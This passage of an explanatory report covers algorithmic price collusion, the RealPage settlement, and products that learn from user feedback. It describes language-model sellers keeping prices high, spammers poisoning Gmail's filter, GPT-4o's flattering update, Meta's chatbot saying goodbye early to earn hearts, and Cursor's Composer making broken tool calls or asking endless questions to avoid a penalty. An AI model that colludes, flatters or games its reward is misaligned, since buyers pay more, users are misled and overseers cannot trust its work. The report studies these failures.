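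Such a plan requires a copy of the rival's table, and it stops working if the rival keeps learning. A seller that knows only that its rival will learn the best reply can instead commit to one price, as in the Stackelberg strategies described earlier. In this market, the best price to commit to is about 1.64, and the learner's best reply is about 1.55. Both are above the competitive price of 1.47. The committed seller earns 0.237 instead of 0.223, and the learner earns 0.295. Buyers pay for both gains, although neither seller threatens the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise between broad families of "reasonable" algorithms that make no threats.

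### Language models as sellers

According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), researchers began testing language models as sellers because Q-learning sellers need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, which made it unclear whether real firms would use them. A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. It already has general knowledge and takes instructions in ordinary language.

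In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. Some kept prices above the competitive level, and at least one did so in both markets. Firms can also coordinate by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms chose how much of several goods to produce. Firms that could remember past rounds divided the market by specialising in different goods, without exchanging messages.

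*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most such studies use identical or nearly identical sellers. Real firms choose different models, write their own instructions and have different information, which could make coordination harder. Because language models act on the text they read, a rival can also influence them by manipulating that text. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) examines such attacks.

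### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, so rivals and researchers can follow them closely. Nobody outside the companies knew which stations had bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues had to infer it from the prices (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024).

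Two of the authors explain the method in a summary with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, the researchers looked for the week in which each of four habits changed most abruptly:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in summer 2017, which suggests that the method detected the software and not just coincidence.

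Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations even without it. For example, a manager who expects a good year may be more willing to buy new software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices help pay for new technology.

Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, but stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. Adopters in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise.

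The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. An earlier version of the study by Assad gave 9 per cent for all stations with competitors and 28 per cent for two-station markets where both adopted. The method also cannot be checked directly. A brand that changed its pricing policy in the summer of 2017 without buying any software could look like an adopter, and using brand-wide adoption as the predictor would not remove that error. The data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices without either program learning to do so.

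### What the RealPage settlement changed

The main American case concerns a shared supplier, RealPage, which sells landlords software that recommends rents. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords pooled confidential data through the software and that its design aligned their rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains a proposed settlement filed in November 2025, which RealPage agreed to follow while the court considered it.

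| Part of the software | Practice the government alleged | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Used competitors' confidential data | Only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Used competitors' confidential data | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Limits on rent changes | "Guardrails" tended to push rents up | Equal limits on rises and falls, set by each landlord |

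RealPage's existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on confidential data must not distinguish areas smaller than the country. RealPage also has to stop surveying landlords for market data and accept a monitor for three years.

The AAI (2026), an American antitrust research and advocacy group, asked the government how these terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. Landlords can still use the same models. If each landlord enters its own data alongside the same public data, their rents may still move together.

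The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (July 2026) sets out a separate proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to let their own claims proceed. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another court approved settlements with renters worth nearly $360 million.

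Some states have also passed laws on pricing algorithms. A New York law signed in October 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses several owners' data to recommend prices. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends.

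In Europe, the legal debate has focused on programs that coordinate without any agreement. Clark and Ershov note that in most jurisdictions, a firm doesn't break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, firms under investigation might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also suggested making software suppliers liable.

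### How a rule reaches the learner

RealPage's models predict how likely people are to apply for a flat or renew a lease, and other parts of the software turn these predictions into a rent. The models are not Q-learning programs rewarded with profit, but the same rules would affect such a program in several ways.

The data rules change what the learner can observe, but not its reward. A program without access to its rivals' confidential rents cannot respond to them, though it can still respond to advertised prices. The symmetry rule changes what the learner can try. If guardrails blocked large rent cuts, the program could not learn how many tenants a large cut would attract, which is another case of selective labels. Equal limits let it collect that evidence.

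Damages reduce profit, but too late for a program to learn from them. Renters began suing in late 2022, and the court approved their settlements almost four years later. A program that updates every day cannot connect a settlement payment with the rents that led to it, so its operator has to subtract an expected penalty from the reward or rule out certain prices.

The age limit on training data causes another delay. RealPage agreed to the terms in November 2025, and a 12-month lease signed then ended in November 2026. Until about then, all the confidential lease data RealPage could train on came from before the settlement.

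None of these studies measures how a pricing learner adjusted after a rule change. The German study compares prices before and after stations apparently adopted software. The closest experimental evidence comes from Calvano and colleagues, who gave pricing programs new partners. The programs' high prices collapsed, then partly returned with further learning. A rule that disrupts coordination only once may therefore have a temporary effect if sellers keep retraining their programs.

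### Collusion or a better reading of demand

Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that critics of RealPage argue it used confidential data to help landlords charge the highest possible rent. RealPage told National Mortgage Professional that its software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions" and is part of the solution to housing costs. The economic case for such software is reasonable. It can detect weak demand early and cut the rent before a flat stands empty, and when demand is strong it can direct scarce flats to the people who value them most. Clark and Ershov also want firms to be free to use all available data, as long as this does not lead to coordination.

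In the simulated market, the harm is easy to calculate. When both sellers charge 1.78 instead of 1.47, buyers pay 21 per cent more per unit and buy 12 per cent less, although underlying demand has not changed. Real markets are harder to judge because costs and demand change all the time.

The German results support the critics. Stations without competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the software, and a station with a neighbour did so only if the neighbour adopted it too. If the software had worked only by predicting demand better, margins should have risen in all these cases. The lawsuits over rents contain detailed allegations, but the settlements do not establish how much the software raised rents. Measuring that would require comparing similar buildings with and without the software, and separating the effect of shared data from that of better forecasts.

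## What developers report from products that learn from their users

Many consumer products learn from reactions that are free to give, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a click on "not spam", whereas misleading a pricing program about demand requires a purchase. Outsiders know how learning from such reactions goes wrong mostly because the companies chose to describe it.

### False reports to a spam filter

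Gmail users can report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, and those reports can end up in the filter's training data. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of Google's experience with abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

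The attack amounts to reward tampering, even though the filter sorts messages and is not a reinforcement learner. It also requires much less access than most of the simulated attacks described earlier, because the spammers need only an email account and don't have to intercept anyone's records.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to make hijacked accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the sending addresses would keep working longer. By looking for clusters of accounts, the researchers identified 1.1 million that spammers had probably taken over, nearly ten times as many as existing clustering methods would have found.

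Bursztein recommends three defences. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, either by capping it or by giving each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, a spammer who files 1,000 reports from one account has the influence of about 7.5 single reports. But 1,000 accounts that file one report each still have the influence of 1,000, and the limit would barely affect a spammer with a million hijacked accounts. It mainly makes spammers pay for accounts. Bursztein says that similar limits on how often one account can act are a major reason black markets in accounts exist.

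The second defence is to compare each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic. Google can run the new filter silently alongside the old one, replay past mail, or run an A/B test, which gives each version to a random share of users. If the new filter accepts most mail from a sender that the old one blocked, engineers can find out why before releasing the new filter to everyone. A patient attacker might still get through by shifting the filter slightly with each update.

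The third check is a trusted test set of known attacks and normal messages, which a new filter must classify correctly before release. Spammers can't relabel these messages, and the set doesn't drift with the filter, so it can reveal a gradual change that the second check misses. The check works only if the set contains the kind of mail the spammers want to get through, and somebody has to keep the set current without relying on user votes.

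Bursztein does not report whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, or how much each defence helped. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system and some secret techniques, so skewing one component would not necessarily get a message delivered. He advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay it. A shop can hardly follow that advice, because it has to tell a card thief within seconds whether an order has gone through.

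Users can also give false feedback to harm others. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores. Bursztein warns companies not to let reports trigger a penalty directly. He also warns them not to assume that the owner of a photo with hundreds of fake likes bought the likes, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get those people punished.

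### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it had posted racist messages, and Microsoft suspended it. There is little public information about how Tay learned, though people often cite it as a learning system that its users corrupted. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

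Some of Tay's offensive tweets involved no learning. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users asked Tay to repeat what they had written, although it also produced offensive replies without being told what to say. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* similarly describes Tay going from parroting such messages to generating them.

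Peter Lee of Microsoft Research attributed Tay's posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which the company did not identify. The episode shows that hostile users could steer what a public chatbot posted. It is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because none of these accounts establishes that Tay had a reward to maximise or that conversations changed its underlying model.

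### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The training went wrong without anyone attacking it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

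OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user announces a plan to quit a job on impulse. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and gets a thumbs-up half the time, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time. If the thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the frank answer scores higher as long as

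$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w,$$

which means that $w$ must be below one third. If one change to the training raises the weight on approval to 0.2, the frank answer still wins. If a second change adds another 0.15, the flattering answer wins, even though neither change would have been enough by itself. In OpenAI's case, too, each change had looked beneficial individually.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and sided with the users. The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

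OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

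It's hard to tell from OpenAI's account how much of the flattery was caused by training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have had to compare versions that differed only in the weight given to user ratings. Meta has published such an experiment.

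### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million past examples to train a program to predict which replies would get a heart. They trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Real users got one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

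| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28 per cent rise is an increase from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is 19 to 37 per cent. For the moderate version it is 1 to 19 per cent, so even a million prompts give only a rough estimate of the smaller effect.

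The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The aggressive version began ending conversations before the user had finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

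The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If such messages kept getting twice the average number, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add about 2 per cent to the total. Han and colleagues think most of the improvement came from a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users may be least able to tell whether a kind answer is also a good one.

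Training for hearts also conflicted with safety, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Han and colleagues tried filtering out examples of this conflict, but that helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. That reward did not fully do so, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions.

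The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That correlation was found among users of ordinary models and could disappear once a model is trained to get more hearts. Rewarding return visits directly would avoid this problem, but they caution that such distant outcomes can be much harder to predict from a single reply.

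### Cursor's five-hour updates

OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Cursor updates its models many times a day, so it comes much closer to the continual learners in the theory. Its approach began with Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the simplified version of Tab's reward given by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

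$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Tab therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25 per cent chance of success. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. If users worked as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

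Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on users' reactions:

1. The current version works with users and generates billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
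4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If there is no significant decline, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

Each cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because reactions to an older version's work are a less reliable guide to improving the current one. User feedback on Composer also usually arrives within an hour, whereas the online shop waits up to two months for chargebacks.

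In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the changes are relative and users kept 80 per cent of edits before, for example, they would now keep about 82 per cent. Response times also fell by 10.3 per cent, so users may have complained less because answers came sooner, whatever their quality.

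### Avoiding a bad score without doing the work

Composer could avoid a negative score by making a broken tool call, because Cursor discarded the examples that contained one. Suppose a successful task scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30 per cent chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0.

Training on the remaining data made the broken call more likely without ever directly rewarding it. In methods of this type, each recorded failure makes an honest attempt less likely next time, so whatever else the model might do becomes more likely, including the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and scoring them −1, as failures, which made an honest attempt the better choice again.

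The second hack was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from continuing to ask. Without a correction, the share of interactions in which Composer edited any code would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

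Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula, but it could include a small penalty for each question. If a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, Composer does better to ask whenever an edit's chance of success is below 50 per cent, however many questions it has already asked. If each question scores −0.2 instead, Composer should make the edit once its chance of success exceeds 40 per cent. Each further question subtracts another 0.2, so Composer can no longer put off an edit indefinitely without lowering its total score.

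Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing. This produces the behaviour Cursor wants in Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, but a programmer who asks Composer for an edit and gets another question still has to wait for the edit.

### Do real users expose a cheating model?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since every step between a user's reaction and the final reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

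The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Cursor's hacks worked because it didn't. A broken call or a third question might have annoyed a user, but the system recorded no score for that annoyance to lower. Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the broken calls.

The chatbot cases are even less favourable. Real users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o in the A/B test, which helped persuade OpenAI to release it, but wider use exposed the flattery within days. At Meta, the version with the most obvious reward hacking received the most hearts. Laboratory studies with simulated users had already suggested that a model could earn approval by misleading people, and in these products the approval of real users also sometimes favoured the worse version.

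The claim is most convincing when users can check the result. If the model's code doesn't run, the programmer will probably delete it, and the deletion counts against the model. But code can also run without errors and contain a security flaw that nobody finds for a year, and until then it stays in place and looks like a success.

### Checking each release

OpenAI took about two days after full release to recognise the problem with GPT-4o and another day to reverse the update. A company releasing a new version every five hours would have put out nine more in those two days, each trained partly on reactions to the one before. To recover, it would have to restore the last good version and also decide which of the feedback collected since then it could still use.

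Small changes can also add up. If Composer's rate of editing fell by 1 per cent with every release, it would be about 28 per cent lower after a week, but each fall might look like noise in a comparison between neighbouring versions. Bursztein's comparison of new and old models therefore works better for a rapidly updated product if the old model is sometimes several weeks old.

Standard benchmarks may miss the same trend. If every task on a benchmark is clearly specified, the model has little reason to ask questions, so its score could stay high even if it asks real users too many. A company also has to track ordinary behaviour, such as how often the model edits, asks questions, refuses or says goodbye.

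A program that predicts users' reactions can help screen a new version of a model before anyone uses it. For ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual changes in heart reactions. However, Meta had not trained those versions to score well on the predictor, and a model trained to do so may have learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because by itself it would mostly reward a positive tone.

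OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own failure. It decided to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch even if the A/B results were good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. It also added tests for flattery and planned a trial phase for volunteers. These checks depend on people spending time with the model, which is feasible for a few updates a year but hard to repeat every five hours. Cursor's published cycle relies on test suites before release and monitoring afterwards.

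### Which agents learn this way in late 2026

Cursor's March 2026 account appears to be the most detailed public description of an agent whose weights change continually in response to live outcomes. No public report seems to describe anyone deliberately steering such an agent. The closest documented cases are the attacks on spam filters, where the feedback was a simple vote.

Other companies describe looser connections between use and training. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes new models for its coding assistant, Copilot, developed with the help of programmers' feedback. Users accepted and kept 20 per cent more characters of suggested code. These were separate model releases, not updates every few hours. OpenAI (2026) announced Presence, a product for businesses that want agents to deal with customers or internal work, and said that agents must adapt as policies and user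 behaviour change. It attributed this adaptation to testing and deployment expertise as well as to the model, which does not imply that customers' reactions train the agents directly.

Personal agents are harder to classify. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, and *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents. According to the Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot learns continuously from feedback and picks up its user's preferences and standards. That could mean that the dot stores notes about the user, that OpenAI retrains a model, or both.

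A dot seems more likely to learn about its user by saving notes than by retraining a model. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that dots choose among OpenAI's general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, depending on the task. Saving a user's preferences in a memory that any of these models can read would be simpler than retraining all of them for each user. OpenAI could still use the feedback to train later models for everyone, but it has not publicly said that it trains on outcomes from dots.

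If dots rely on memory, a false or misleading entry would mainly affect one user's agent, although that agent may have access to the user's email and other accounts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. The check might stop a harmful action prompted by a bad entry, but it would not correct the entry.

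There appears to be no public evidence on whether Muse, Meta's personal agent, learns from its users. Han and colleagues' experiment shows that Meta has trained chat models on users' reactions and tested them on the public. But the experiment took place before Muse existed and trained each version only once, so it doesn't show how Muse learns.

Cursor's plans would give each user more influence over training. Jackson and colleagues want to train versions of Composer for particular organisations. Among millions of users, one person's false reactions are a tiny part of the data, but in a company with 50 programmers they are about 2 per cent. The cap on each user's share that Bursztein recommends would do little there, because everyone's share is already large. Cursor also expects agents to work for hours before a user judges the result. Each judgement should then be more informative, but there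 will be fewer, so each false one will count for more.

Developers have good reason to leave out details that outsiders would need to judge these risks, because the same details would help anyone who wanted to steer the model. Google keeps some of its spam defences secret, Microsoft never identified Tay's vulnerability, and Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and actual hearts. OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings, and Cursor has not published Composer's full reward. Developers might not recognise successful steering themselves, since a patient attacker's false approvals could look just like genuine approvals from satisfied customers.
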